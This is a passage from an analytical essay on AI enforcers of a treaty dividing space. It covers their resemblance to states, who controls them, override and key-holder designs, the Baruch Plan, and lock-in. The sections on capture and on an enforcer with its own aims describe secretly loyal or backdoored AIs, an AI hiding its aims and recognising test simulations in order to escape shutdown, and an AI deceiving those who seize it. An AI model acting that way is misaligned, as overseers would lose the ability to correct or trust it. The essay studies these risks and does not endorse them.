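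Growth has the same effect, as it does in a nightwatchman's colony. If A's industry and army double in a year while the enforcer stays at 50, A will have 80 and can ignore the enforcer.

Weapons alone would not make the enforcer secure either, because it might depend on A for electricity and spare parts. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a dominant institution has loyal AIs for every essential job, including energy production and manufacturing, so the rest of the population can't harm it by refusing to work. An enforcer with its own industry would be much harder to remove and would look much more like a state. Their main uncertainty is about computer security. Where power is very centralised, a single successful hack might cause damage worldwide, which it couldn't do in a less centralised world.

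### Two jobs that need the same tools

The best support for the second step is the overlap between what an institution must control to guard a division and what it must control to guard itself. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively think a dominant institution must control only a short list of things, including unauthorised space travel and military capabilities. They think it could probably leave the spread of ideas alone, because if its AIs are truly loyal, the population's beliefs don't threaten it.

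An enforcer of the division has to control the same two things. Its main job is to stop launches, but it must also control weapons, because others could use them to defend a launch site and because a fast probe is itself a weapon. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, one kilogram carries about as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. An inspector who made sure nobody could misuse such launches would already be practising arms control.

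The overlap doesn't prove that every enforcer is supreme. Finnveden and colleagues start with an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make as many loyal AIs as it wants, and tries to survive and keep its power. An enforcer might lack that dominance and the ability to make those AIs. If it had both, its task would give it a reason to survive and keep its power, because the division would go unenforced if anyone removed it. An enforcer that begins with a decisive lead could therefore keep that lead largely by enforcing the division well.

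According to Finnveden and colleagues, an institution that already held all the accessible resources in space could stop guarding against escape, because a fugitive would have nothing left to build with. A treaty enforcer differs in that it would still have to protect owners from one another after every star had an owner. Defence dominance would make that task easier but not unnecessary.

### Upholding a border and drawing one

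If A and B agreed on how to divide the territory and the AI only enforces their agreement, then A and B seem to have allocated it. A bailiff who evicts a squatter likewise doesn't decide who owns the house. This is a fair objection to the third step, and it is correct on the day the treaty is signed.

A treaty-enforcing AI has more power over territory when its code leaves more territorial questions unsettled. For example, stars move relative to one another, so if the treaty draws a border through space between A and B, some stars will eventually drift across it. If the code doesn't specify whether a star that crosses the border changes owner, the enforcer must either award it to one side itself or ask A and B, who may disagree. A list of named stars would avoid this problem but leave others, such as who owns a star that forms later.

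Bostrom also refers to "major features", plural, and lists taxation alongside territory, so on a strict reading an agency that controlled only territory might not qualify. But enforcement requires other powers too. Consensus-1 has to uphold a speed limit on AI development, which is probably the most important industry in that world. A nightwatchman has to control weapons and the creation of new superintelligences. If Forethought's tentative suggestion about taxes were adopted, the nightwatchman would have both powers Bostrom gives as examples.

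### One agency or many copies

Consensus-1 runs on many chips, but while they are all on Earth they can exchange messages in a fraction of a second, so it is reasonable to treat it as one agency. It is harder to treat the nightwatchmen as one agency, because messages between galaxies take millions of years.

Bostrom allows that several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. The Milky Way and Andromeda are too close to qualify, since each could eventually send probes to the other. A single nightwatchman is likewise not a singleton, because independent neighbours are within reach of its star system. So either the whole network is one agency or there is no singleton.

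The copies would start with the same code, and Bostrom's example of shared values suggests that this could be enough to coordinate them. Identical AIs given the same facts would probably reach the same decision without communicating. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if every expedition had stable values, its colony could stay true to the original across very large distances. A procedure fixed in advance could settle any differences between colonies that met after a long separation.

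But the copies won't all have the same facts, because news of a discovery travels no faster than any other message. If the copies in the Milky Way ban a dangerous new experiment, the ban can't take effect in Andromeda until word of it arrives. The network therefore acts as a single agency on questions the code settles in advance, but its copies decide separately on questions that come up later.

Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that, in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will make it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies, which would end even slow contact between distant groups of galaxies. If the nightwatchmen were still running, each isolated group could then have its own singleton. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off around then.

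### Supremacy without government

The fifth step is the weakest, because being able to win any fight is different from deciding policy. In many democracies the army could overthrow the government, but generals don't set the school curriculum or the rate of income tax. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues argue that the dominant institution they describe could make revolution impossible and still let the population change the system by voting.

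The comparison with an army is limited because generals need thousands of soldiers to obey them, and soldiers may refuse to fire on their neighbours. An AI that controlled its own weapons would not need soldiers, so its restraint would have to come from its code or from whoever controls it.

Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that the people living under it would hardly notice. It might secure only a few background conditions, such as safety from attack, and leave everything else to them. He accepts that some singletons would micromanage or keep expanding their powers, as large human bureaucracies often do, but warns against assuming that all would. A supreme enforcer could therefore leave people alone, though his description doesn't establish how likely that is.

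Some people would notice even a very restrained enforcer. A teacher in a nightwatchman's colony might never come across it, but an engineer trying to build a large factory or train a new superintelligence would have to deal with it straight away. In the three-way scenario from the AI Futures Project, the treaty disrupts ordinary life before Consensus-1 is running. AI companies ration their services, the economy is in disarray, and the surveillance needed to find hidden data centres and laboratories is "stifling, but bearable".

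The same story also shows how such an enforcer's role might be limited. After the treaty takes effect, the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, and nothing in the scenario suggests that Consensus-1 helps or hinders this. A change of government on Earth doesn't alter anyone's share of the stars. The scenario is fiction, but its writer evidently saw no contradiction in an AI policing the great powers without intervening in who governs them.

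A division of space might even be enforced without anyone ruling. Bostrom imagines a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favor one another. Suppose that obeying the code costs a colony 5 units of wealth a year, and that each other colony that follows it provides benefits worth 1 unit a year. The first few colonies join at a loss, but once more than five have joined, every newcomer gains by joining, and the code can spread to everyone. For a division of space, the code might require colonies to shun anyone who holds stolen stars.

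Bostrom would still call this a singleton if the code were detailed enough to coordinate the whole society towards some goal. A simple ban on theft probably falls below that threshold, though he doesn't say exactly where it lies. There is more doubt about whether the code would work, because each colony has to be able to tell who is complying, and a colony that has stolen a whole galaxy may not mind losing its trading partners.

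### How the four designs compare

By Weber's test, the enforcer looks more like a state in the colonies than in the solar system. On Earth, governments had police and armies long before the enforcer, and their right to use force doesn't come from it. In a colony, the nightwatchman arrives on the first probe. Forethought wants it to let the inhabitants govern themselves however they like, provided they respect the code, so any police force they set up would operate from the start within limits the nightwatchman enforced. This is close to Weber's description of a state, which decides how far others may use force. If the colonists also accepted the code as legitimate, the main part of Weber's definition left unmet would be that a state is a human community.

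| Design | Can it defeat every threat to itself? | Does it control major features of its domain? | Does it meet Weber's definition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central enforcer (Consensus-1) | Yes, once it runs on most AI chips, provided nobody has escaped | Yes: the division of space and the pace of AI development | No, as long as governments use force in their own right | A singleton, but not a world government unless it uses its power more widely |
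| Nightwatchman on every probe | Yes, in its own star system, if it keeps its lead as the colony grows | Yes: territory, weapons, new AIs and perhaps taxes | Nearly, if the colonists accept its code | Close to a minimal state in each system; the network is a singleton only on questions settled in advance |
| Resource-cap enforcer | Only if its reserves exceed those of any coalition that forms | Yes: the size of every holding, the borders and communications between owners | Partly: nobody else may own enough to overpower the others, but owners keep their own forces | A singleton if its reserves are large enough, otherwise a hegemon |
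| Alarm-only monitor | No | No, it only reports | No | Neither a singleton nor a government |

The resource-cap enforcer may be the most like a government in its daily work because it draws borders and can break up alliances, but its hold on power is less certain than a nightwatchman's. The monitor's neighbours could form a singleton if they always acted together on its alarms, but they would then hold the power, and the monitor would be one of their tools.

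### Holding power and using it

Suppose the division of the stars is in force and A's government cancels an election. The enforcer could reinstate the election within a week, but it does nothing because its code covers only the stars. It has the power to govern A but isn't using it.

The first four steps show at most that an enforcer holds this power. They succeed for a central enforcer with a decisive lead and, on the questions its code settles in advance, for a network of nightwatchmen. Because guarding the division overlaps with self-preservation, designers can't easily give an AI the means to guard the division without also giving it the means to guard itself. These points don't establish whether an enforcer would ever interfere in an election.

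Nozick's argument shows that people who want only protection could create something like a state. But it supports only a minimal state, and it doesn't justify imposing the division on people who never signed the treaty. Bostrom's nearly invisible singleton, and the institution that prevents revolts but allows votes, show that supremacy and self-government are compatible, but neither is evidence that an actual enforcer would restrain itself.

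The enforcer would certainly govern within its own field. It would make the final decision on who may launch, and probably on who may build certain machines or train certain AIs, and it would impose its decisions by force. Its power might also affect what people do outside that field, even without being used. If A's ministers planned a large new space industry, they would be wise to ask the enforcer first, because it might mistake the factories for preparations to cheat.

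Forethought contrasts its nightwatchman with a "sovereign AI" that makes all the important decisions in each star system. Both would need lasting superiority over the colony and would have to watch its industry closely, so they differ mainly in their instructions. Forethought would probably oppose the whole proposal without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code.

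## Who controls the enforcer

Anyone able to change a nightwatchman's instructions could turn it into a sovereign AI. Someone has to train the AI, write its code, decide what the code means in cases nobody foresaw, amend it when it proves wrong, and build the machines it runs on. Each of these jobs gives a person, group, state or AI an opportunity to capture the enforcer and use it for their own ends.

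### The chain of control

A coup today needs soldiers to surround the parliament and officials to keep the country running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal only to them. They could build AIs that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to someone else. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Someone could take control of an enforcer in the same ways, and would gain power over more than one country because an enforcer is strong enough to defeat any army.

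The company that trains the AI has the earliest opportunity to take control of it. In one of Forethought's examples, a chief executive replaces the staff with obedient AIs and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until one runs military robots. Inspectors from A and B who examined only the finished enforcer would miss the introduction of that loyalty several generations earlier.

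Forethought believed in 2025 that this would be hard to do to a prominent AI unnoticed, because it took so much technical work. That protection weakens as AI does more of the work. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September 2026 at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development.

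Building the enforcer jointly helps because each side's experts will look hard for a hidden loyalty to the other. But Forethought warns that auditors may miss a secret loyalty if their own AI is weaker than the developer's or if they can't see the training data. If B is a year behind in AI, its inspectors might approve a machine they don't understand. Both teams could also miss a loyalty to a contractor that supplied their inspection tools.

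Someone who helps write the code can gain an advantage by leaving a gap in it, without hiding anything. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. An enforcer instructed to protect the division and obey a joint council would have the same defect. If the council ordered it to seize C's launch sites in case C cheated one day, the two instructions would conflict, and the people who left the gap might profit from it.

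The drafters of a treaty that has to last for millions of years can't foresee every case, so somebody must interpret it. Suppose B builds a large array of mirrors near the Sun. The mirrors could power factories or push probes towards other stars with concentrated light, and the code bans "preparations to launch". If the AI decides whether the mirrors count as preparations, it is making law about how people use the Sun, a power that would belong to the majority on a council if the council decided instead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* observes that the most obvious arrangement for an AGI project would give its governing board the final say on unclear parts of the AI's constitution and on any changes to it. The constitution would then bind the AI only for as long as the board approved of it.

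*AI-Enabled Coups* also asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. An enforcer could easily face one. If A holds a disputed election and two people claim to be president, both may send the enforcer instructions in A's name. It can't obey both, and if it chooses one, it helps decide who governs A, even though its code covers only the stars. If it ignores both, A loses its share of control until the dispute is over, which might benefit B.

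The right to amend the code gives more power over the enforcer than the right to interpret it, because someone who can change the text can use the enforcer for a different purpose without having to defend a reading of the existing text that others will accept.

Finally, someone has to make the chips, supply the electricity and repair the weapons. Consensus-1 runs on chips that can run nothing else, which protects it against a government that wants to load a different AI, but not against a chip designer who has built in a backdoor. Forethought warns that if one project's AIs design most of a country's military systems, those systems may share the same weaknesses, so a single hacker could seize or disable many of them at once. An enforcer made of identical machines would be even more vulnerable. The hacker might not need to seize most of the machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions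 when the rest of the army stayed out of the fight. An enforcer that ran its own factories would prevent outsiders from gaining control through its suppliers, but it would also prevent its makers from using that route to correct a mistake.

The likely captors discussed so far are a single power or a single company, but A's president and B's leader could also capture the enforcer together. In an interview in Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo points out that a president can't do much with nuclear weapons in a domestic power struggle, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in one. Joint control protects the two governments from each other but not their citizens, because the two leaders could agree to use the enforcer against their own parliaments and so help each other stay in office.

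*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies buy their AI from several providers, and that governments avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. An enforcer is about as centralised as a military system can be, so its supporters would have to argue that a race to the stars is one of the risks that make centralising necessary.

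### An enforcer with its own aims

The AI itself might take control of enforcement. In November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that nobody knows how to make an AI model reliably behave as its developers want. According to Faisal, they added that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. An enforcer would be far more capable than any system the institute has tested.

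Kokotajlo's explanation is that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A very capable AI that noticed its aims differed from its makers' might hide this until it no longer had to. Developers of most AI systems can hope to catch such a fault after release and switch the system off. They have less time with an enforcer, because it gains the power to refuse shutdown on the day A and B arm it. They can simulate that day repeatedly, but an AI that recognizes the simulations could behave well in all of them. Kokotajlo thinks that advanced AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, but that a decade of careful work, with a great deal of help from trustworthy AIs, would probably solve the problem.

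Even a small difference in aims could defeat the treaty's purpose. If A and B trained the enforcer to minimize violations, it might conclude that the surest method was to stop anyone from building a spacecraft. Nobody would then ever reach the stars that the treaty had divided.

The enforcer could also deceive the people who seized it. Forethought notes that people might stage a coup with an AI that only pretends to share their goals, and that the coup might succeed until the AI took power from them. A general who stole the enforcer would depend on it for protection against everyone else and would find it hard to check its loyalty.

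### Rules for a project that might rule the world

The nearest thing to a plan for governing a treaty-enforcing AI is Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which is about the first project to build AGI. Because such a project could become a de facto world government, Forethought asks how people should set it up. It describes its recommendations as weakly held, and they take only this one risk into account.

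Forethought wants governments to run the project, because company boards weren't designed to handle political power, and an AI that answers to a chief executive could make that person a dictator. It prefers several governments to one, because if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Both recommendations suit a treaty enforcer, since governments must sign a treaty between A and B, and neither A nor B would accept an enforcer that the other ran alone.

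The recommendation that only democracies should govern an AGI project doesn't carry over to a treaty enforcer. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters adds far more moral diversity than going from there to the whole world. Neither argument helps if B is a dictatorship, because the enforcer has to bind B, and B would regard an enforcer run by A and its democratic allies as a weapon against it. Proponents of dividing space therefore have to accept formal power for an authoritarian state, which Forethought is reluctant to do.

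Interim terms cause more trouble. Forethought wants the project's first arrangements to expire, so that people can design better ones with the help of advanced AI. It models this on Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation that several governments set up under temporary rules in 1964 and gave permanent rules some years later. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a deadline of five years after AGI arrives, or 2045 if that comes sooner. But if A and B both knew that their enforcer would switch off in 2045, each would spend 2044 preparing to launch, and the commitment problem would return.

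They could instead let the old rules continue until both sides agree on new ones. This prevents a race at the deadline, but whichever side likes the old rules can keep them by refusing to negotiate. They might do better to make the division permanent and let only the arrangements for interpreting it expire, although the mirrors near the Sun show how much an interpreter can change.

Forethought recommends fixing each country's voting weight because advanced technology could make populations grow very quickly, whether through digital citizens or artificial wombs. Under one person, one vote, the country that grew fastest would take control. The problem would be worse in space, where one country could fill a galaxy with voters. Forethought wants the votes weighted because equal votes for every country would give each person in about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much voting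 power as an American. It admits that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate.

Weighting votes achieves little, though, when there are only two powers. If a simple majority decides, a power with 52 per cent of the votes controls the enforcer, while an even split gives each power a veto. Forethought's international project would give the United States 52 per cent, enough to take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as setting limits on the AI's constitution or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could still block any of these, since everyone else would have only 48 per cent. Allies who would otherwise have no say might accept such terms, but a rival great power almost certainly wouldn't.

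Outsiders need reassurance because fear of a world government could lead them to steal the AI, neglect safety or bomb the data centres. The international project would offer cooperative outsiders a share of the profits, access to its AI, a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. An enforcer could make that promise more credible. A promise from A and B to leave C alone has the same commitment problem as their promises to each other, but the enforcer will uphold it if they write it into the code. C would then need to know who can change the code.

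### The override dilemma

Suppose the enforcer finds a forbidden probe on B's territory and is about to seize it. If B's government can call off the seizure, the enforcer is useless against B. If only A's government can, A has a weapon and B has lost its protection. Whoever can overrule the enforcer holds its power, and the commitment lasts only as long as they choose to honor it. If nobody can overrule it, the commitment is firm, but the AI is sovereign in its field and everyone has to live with any mistakes in its code.

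An override that works only when A and B both agree avoids part of this dilemma. Neither can use it to cheat the other, and a change they both want breaks no promise between them. But together they could use it to take C's stars, or to break a promise to colonists who have no key. Each can also veto repairs, so if the code contains an error that favours A, A has little reason to agree to correct it.

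The risk an override poses depends on what it does. An off switch is no use to a would-be dictator, because it can't make the enforcer attack anyone, but it is ideal for a cheat who needs only a few unsupervised days to launch. If several parties share the power to give new orders, a lone cheat can't use it, but a conspiracy among them can use it for almost anything.

In Forethought's plan for an international project, the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, in case the United States tries to take them over. Each founding country also holds part of the encrypted AI model, and two-thirds of them must agree to unlock it. These are sensible precautions for a development project, where stopping mainly causes delay. But if any one country could use a kill switch on an enforcer, it could shut the enforcer down and have a chance to launch.

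The override might also fail. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand an AI, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The paper argues that people could not keep this control over a superintelligence, because they would be struggling against something faster and better at strategy than they are. If that is right, every superintelligent enforcer is sovereign, even if its makers hold an override.

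That argument is weaker against an AI that wants people to be able to correct it, since there would then be no struggle. But nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI wants this, and the makers of an enforcer would want it to resist some corrections. Consensus-1's designers give up the ability to change its goals or override its decisions, because otherwise neither side would trust it.

### Five people with keys

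A and B could divide the override among several people, as a middle option between one override and none. Suppose five people each hold a key that helps unlock the code, each has a 0.1 probability of being corrupt, meaning that they would use the key to help a captor, and one person's corruption doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

If any single key unlocks the code, the enforcer is safe only when all five holders are honest. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which leaves a probability of about 0.41 that somebody can capture it. If unlocking the code takes three keys, at least three holders must be corrupt:

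10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

Requiring three keys instead of one therefore makes capture almost fifty times less likely. Requiring all five reduces the probability to one in 100,000, but any one holder can then block every repair, whether through corruption, stubbornness, illness or a grudge. If each holder has a 0.1 probability of refusing a necessary repair, the probability that at least one refuses is again about 0.41. When only three keys are required, blocking a repair takes three refusals. The probability of that is about 0.009, so with these numbers three keys protect equally well against capture and obstruction.

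People who hold the same office under the same treaty rarely fail independently. Suppose half of each holder's risk comes from a shared cause that has a 0.05 probability of corrupting all five together. Each holder's total risk is still 0.1, but the results change a great deal.

| Keys needed to change the code | Probability of capture if holders fail independently | Probability of capture if half the risk is shared | Fewest holders who can block a repair |
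|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 1 |

With three keys, capture becomes six times as likely as before. Adding a fourth or fifth key hardly helps, because safeguards that rely on outvoting corrupt holders fail when every holder is corrupt. The extra keys also make repairs easier to block.

It is easy to find single causes that could compromise several keys. If A's government appoints three of the five holders, anyone who captures that government can replace those three and get all the keys they need. A single flaw in the locks could expose every key. Forethought describes a military coup in which plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers rely on, so that it tells them all the coup already has broad support. Five key-holders who all asked the same AI whether an amendment was safe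 would be no better protected than those officers, especially if that AI were the enforcer.

The risk also accumulates. If a new panel of five independent holders takes over every ten years, and each panel has a probability of about 0.009 of being captured, the probability that at least one panel is captured within a thousand years is about 0.58. Whoever captured a panel might never have to give up control of the enforcer.

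### The Baruch Plan

Governments have argued before about an enforcement body that no great power could block. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

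Baruch told the commission that the permanent members of the Security Council must not be able to veto the punishment of violators: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He had a point, because a country that can veto its own punishment has little to fear from cheating.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied a few days later with his own plan, which would have banned atomic weapons first, destroyed existing ones within three months, and kept the veto. The Soviet government objected that without a veto it would be at the mercy of a majority, and most UN members at the time sided with the United States. The Soviets also regarded foreign inspection and management of their industry as interference in their internal affairs, and they did not want to open their territory and give up any bomb programme while the Americans still had their bombs.

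In December 1946 the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The veto may not have been the deciding issue, since Stalin had already ordered a large bomb programme and historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any system of control.

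An AI enforcer might answer the objection about majorities. Baruch's authority would have had a board, on which the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted. An AI with a fixed code has no board, so B could agree to it without trusting A's allies. But B would have to believe that the AI really followed the code, and the power with the most advanced AI would probably have built most of it. The Soviet Union would hardly have felt safer with an American-built AI in place of the board.

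The objection about the order of events would also apply. Until the enforcer works, the power that leads in AI keeps its lead, while its rival has to admit inspectors and hold back its own programme. To reduce this problem, both sides in the Consensus-1 scenarios replace their chips at the same pace. Baruch could offer nothing similar, because only one side had bombs to give up.

Kokotajlo's group now recommends something closer to what the Soviet Union wanted. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country in AI 2040 regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing, with no single global regulator. Like the alarm-only monitor, this arrangement would do little against a probe that has already left.

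### What governments say they would accept

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, according to the Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

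An enforcer that nobody could overrule would plainly break Burnham's principle. One with a joint override would arguably satisfy it, but the principle doesn't settle which humans should be in control. If only the leaders of A and B could use the override, humans would control the enforcer, but almost nobody on Earth would have a say in what it did. Britain is also unlikely to be one of the two powers that build it, and governments in a crisis often accept limits that they would publicly reject at other times.

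Burnham spoke during a public argument among AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if human control made those decisions worse.

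Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, interprets him as separating the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work on their own.

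An enforcer doesn't fall clearly on either side of that line. Its supporters can call it a machine with one job, like a self-driving car. But if B's citizens held a legitimate democratic vote to leave the treaty and launch their own probes, the enforcer's job would be to stop what they voted for. Any binding treaty limits later voters to some extent, but they can leave an ordinary treaty if they accept the consequences. An enforcer strong enough to do its job would take that choice away.

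In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) raises a related objection to handing control to a benevolent AI. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under such a system, or when most of humanity would consent to it. An enforcer limited to the stars would leave far more to voters than the AI ruler she has in mind, but her question about consent still applies, especially to the secret treaties in the Consensus-1 stories.

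None of the executives explained how people would keep control of a superintelligence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the direction of society. He says in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that people agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that every alternative he knows of to this outcome is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all.

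If Mowshowitz is right, A and B can't rely on a joint override for long, because control would eventually pass to the AI or to whoever outmanoeuvred the other key-holders. They can use his exception only while neither can build a superintelligence in secret. The exception would leave them without an enforcer strong enough to police the stars, though it might also delay the probes.

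## Why a bad enforcer or a bad division could last

Suppose A's president captures the enforcer, or A and B sign a division that their citizens' grandchildren consider unjust. An AI enforcer would weaken most of the things that have helped people outlive many bad rulers and bad treaties. The result could be lock-in, where an important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change.

### How bad governments have ended

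Foreign rivals brought down many past regimes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which fell after twelve years when Germany lost World War II. Rivals can also change a country without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

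Bostrom adds that a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, absorb their technology, or have a revolution inspired by their success. A bad singleton has no competitors, so nothing outside it can correct its mistakes.

Even an enforcer that nobody has captured would remove some of this outside pressure. Suppose B's government enslaves the colonists in one of its galaxies. A might want to send a fleet to free them, but the enforcer's job is to keep A out of B's territory. Unless the code makes an exception for slavery, the enforcer protects B's government from the invasion that might have ended it.

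Emigration has often helped people who could not change their government. The Cato Institute warns that the victims of a world government could not "vote with their feet". Space would not offer an escape under Forethought's nightwatchman design, because every ship that leaves carries a copy of the enforcer. Once the division covers every reachable star, there is also no unclaimed star to flee to, so refugees from B would need A's permission to settle.

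Other regimes have softened when their leaders died. In extracts from an essay on lasting totalitarianism (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao's. An AI doesn't age, and nobody can assassinate one that has copies in many places. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

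Death may matter less than these examples suggest. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons. But one is that soldiers and officials change sides, which AI soldiers loyal to a captor would not do.

New technology has also upset old regimes and beliefs. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues think this happens mainly when competing groups are fairly evenly matched, so that a new invention can decide who wins. An enforcer that already outmatched everyone could adopt the invention itself or ban it.

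This applies only to what the enforcer controls. If its code covers only the stars, voters or rebels could still replace A's government on Earth.

### A despotism without neighbours

In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued against merging all states into one. He accepted that separate states are always at risk of war, but he preferred that risk to a universal monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism".

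Scholars disagree about what worried Kant about a world state. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to uniting states by force. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) argues that Kant thought any world state would be in more danger of despotism than an ordinary state, for two reasons. Its affairs would be so remote from most people's lives that people would lose interest in debating them. And its ruler, with no rivals to fear, would have less need for the industry and commerce that depend on people being free.

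Both reasons would apply even more strongly in space. A colonist in Andromeda who wrote to a council on Earth would wait five million years for a reply. And a captor whose AIs ran all the factories wouldn't need a free and prosperous population, whether or not the captor had rivals.

Kant thought a despotic world state would eventually collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. That was reasonable when a ruler's orders travelled by horse and depended on distant officials. But with a copy of the enforcing AI at every star, the law could be as strong at the frontier as at home, provided the copies did not drift from the original.

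Caplan came to a similar conclusion from the history of the twentieth century. To last, a totalitarian state must find successors who won't reform it. But while it has free rivals, it can't shield those successors from foreign ideas without falling dangerously behind. A world government has no rivals, so it could shut those ideas out. Caplan therefore thought the great political danger was movement towards world government, and the great technological danger was anything that helps solve the problem of succession. A captured enforcer could bring about both dangers.

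Caplan gave a probability of 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, a figure he quotes in a later post on Econlib (2008). He admitted that this involved guesswork. The figure covers every route to such a government, not specifically AI, so it isn't an estimate of how likely an enforcer is to go bad.

### Preserving the code

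Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AIs could keep exactly the same aims for a million years. It would have to preserve its goal without loss, keep its AIs faithful to that goal, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting its work. They argue that all three are feasible, but not that anyone is likely to do this.

Writing preserves a goal imperfectly. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. An institution with advanced AI could instead store an artificial mind that had discussed the goal at length with the founders, and consult it whenever a new problem arose.

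A stored mind is a long string of numbers, and faulty hardware occasionally changes a number. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy has a 0.01 probability of failing in a given year. With three copies, the majority fails only if at least two of them do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With nine copies, at least five must fail, and the probability drops to about 0.00000001. The table shows how the risk builds up if the institution repairs any faulty copies at the end of each year.

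| Copies | Probability that the majority fails in one year | Within a million years | Within a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 3 | 0.0003 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 9 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | Almost certain |
| 15 | 0.0000000000006 | 0.0000006 | 0.0006 |

Increasing the number of copies from nine to fifteen reduces the risk of failure within a billion years from near certainty to less than one in a thousand. Engineers have more efficient methods than plain copying. Redundancy also works for calculations, because several machines can perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

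These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. Finnveden and colleagues consider this a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer damages everything in it at once, so the copies must be far apart. Error correction preserves a bad code just as well as a good one. If A and B made a mistake in the original, or a captor rewrote every copy on the first day, fifteen copies would preserve that version for a billion years.

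### Keeping the AI faithful

Preserving the code achieves little unless the AI follows it. Finnveden and colleagues think the founders of a lasting institution would find it easier than AI companies do to give an AI the right goal. The founders could work slowly, because a dominant institution can ban less reliable competitors, and they would need only AI of about human ability. Giving a superintelligent enforcer the right goal would be harder.

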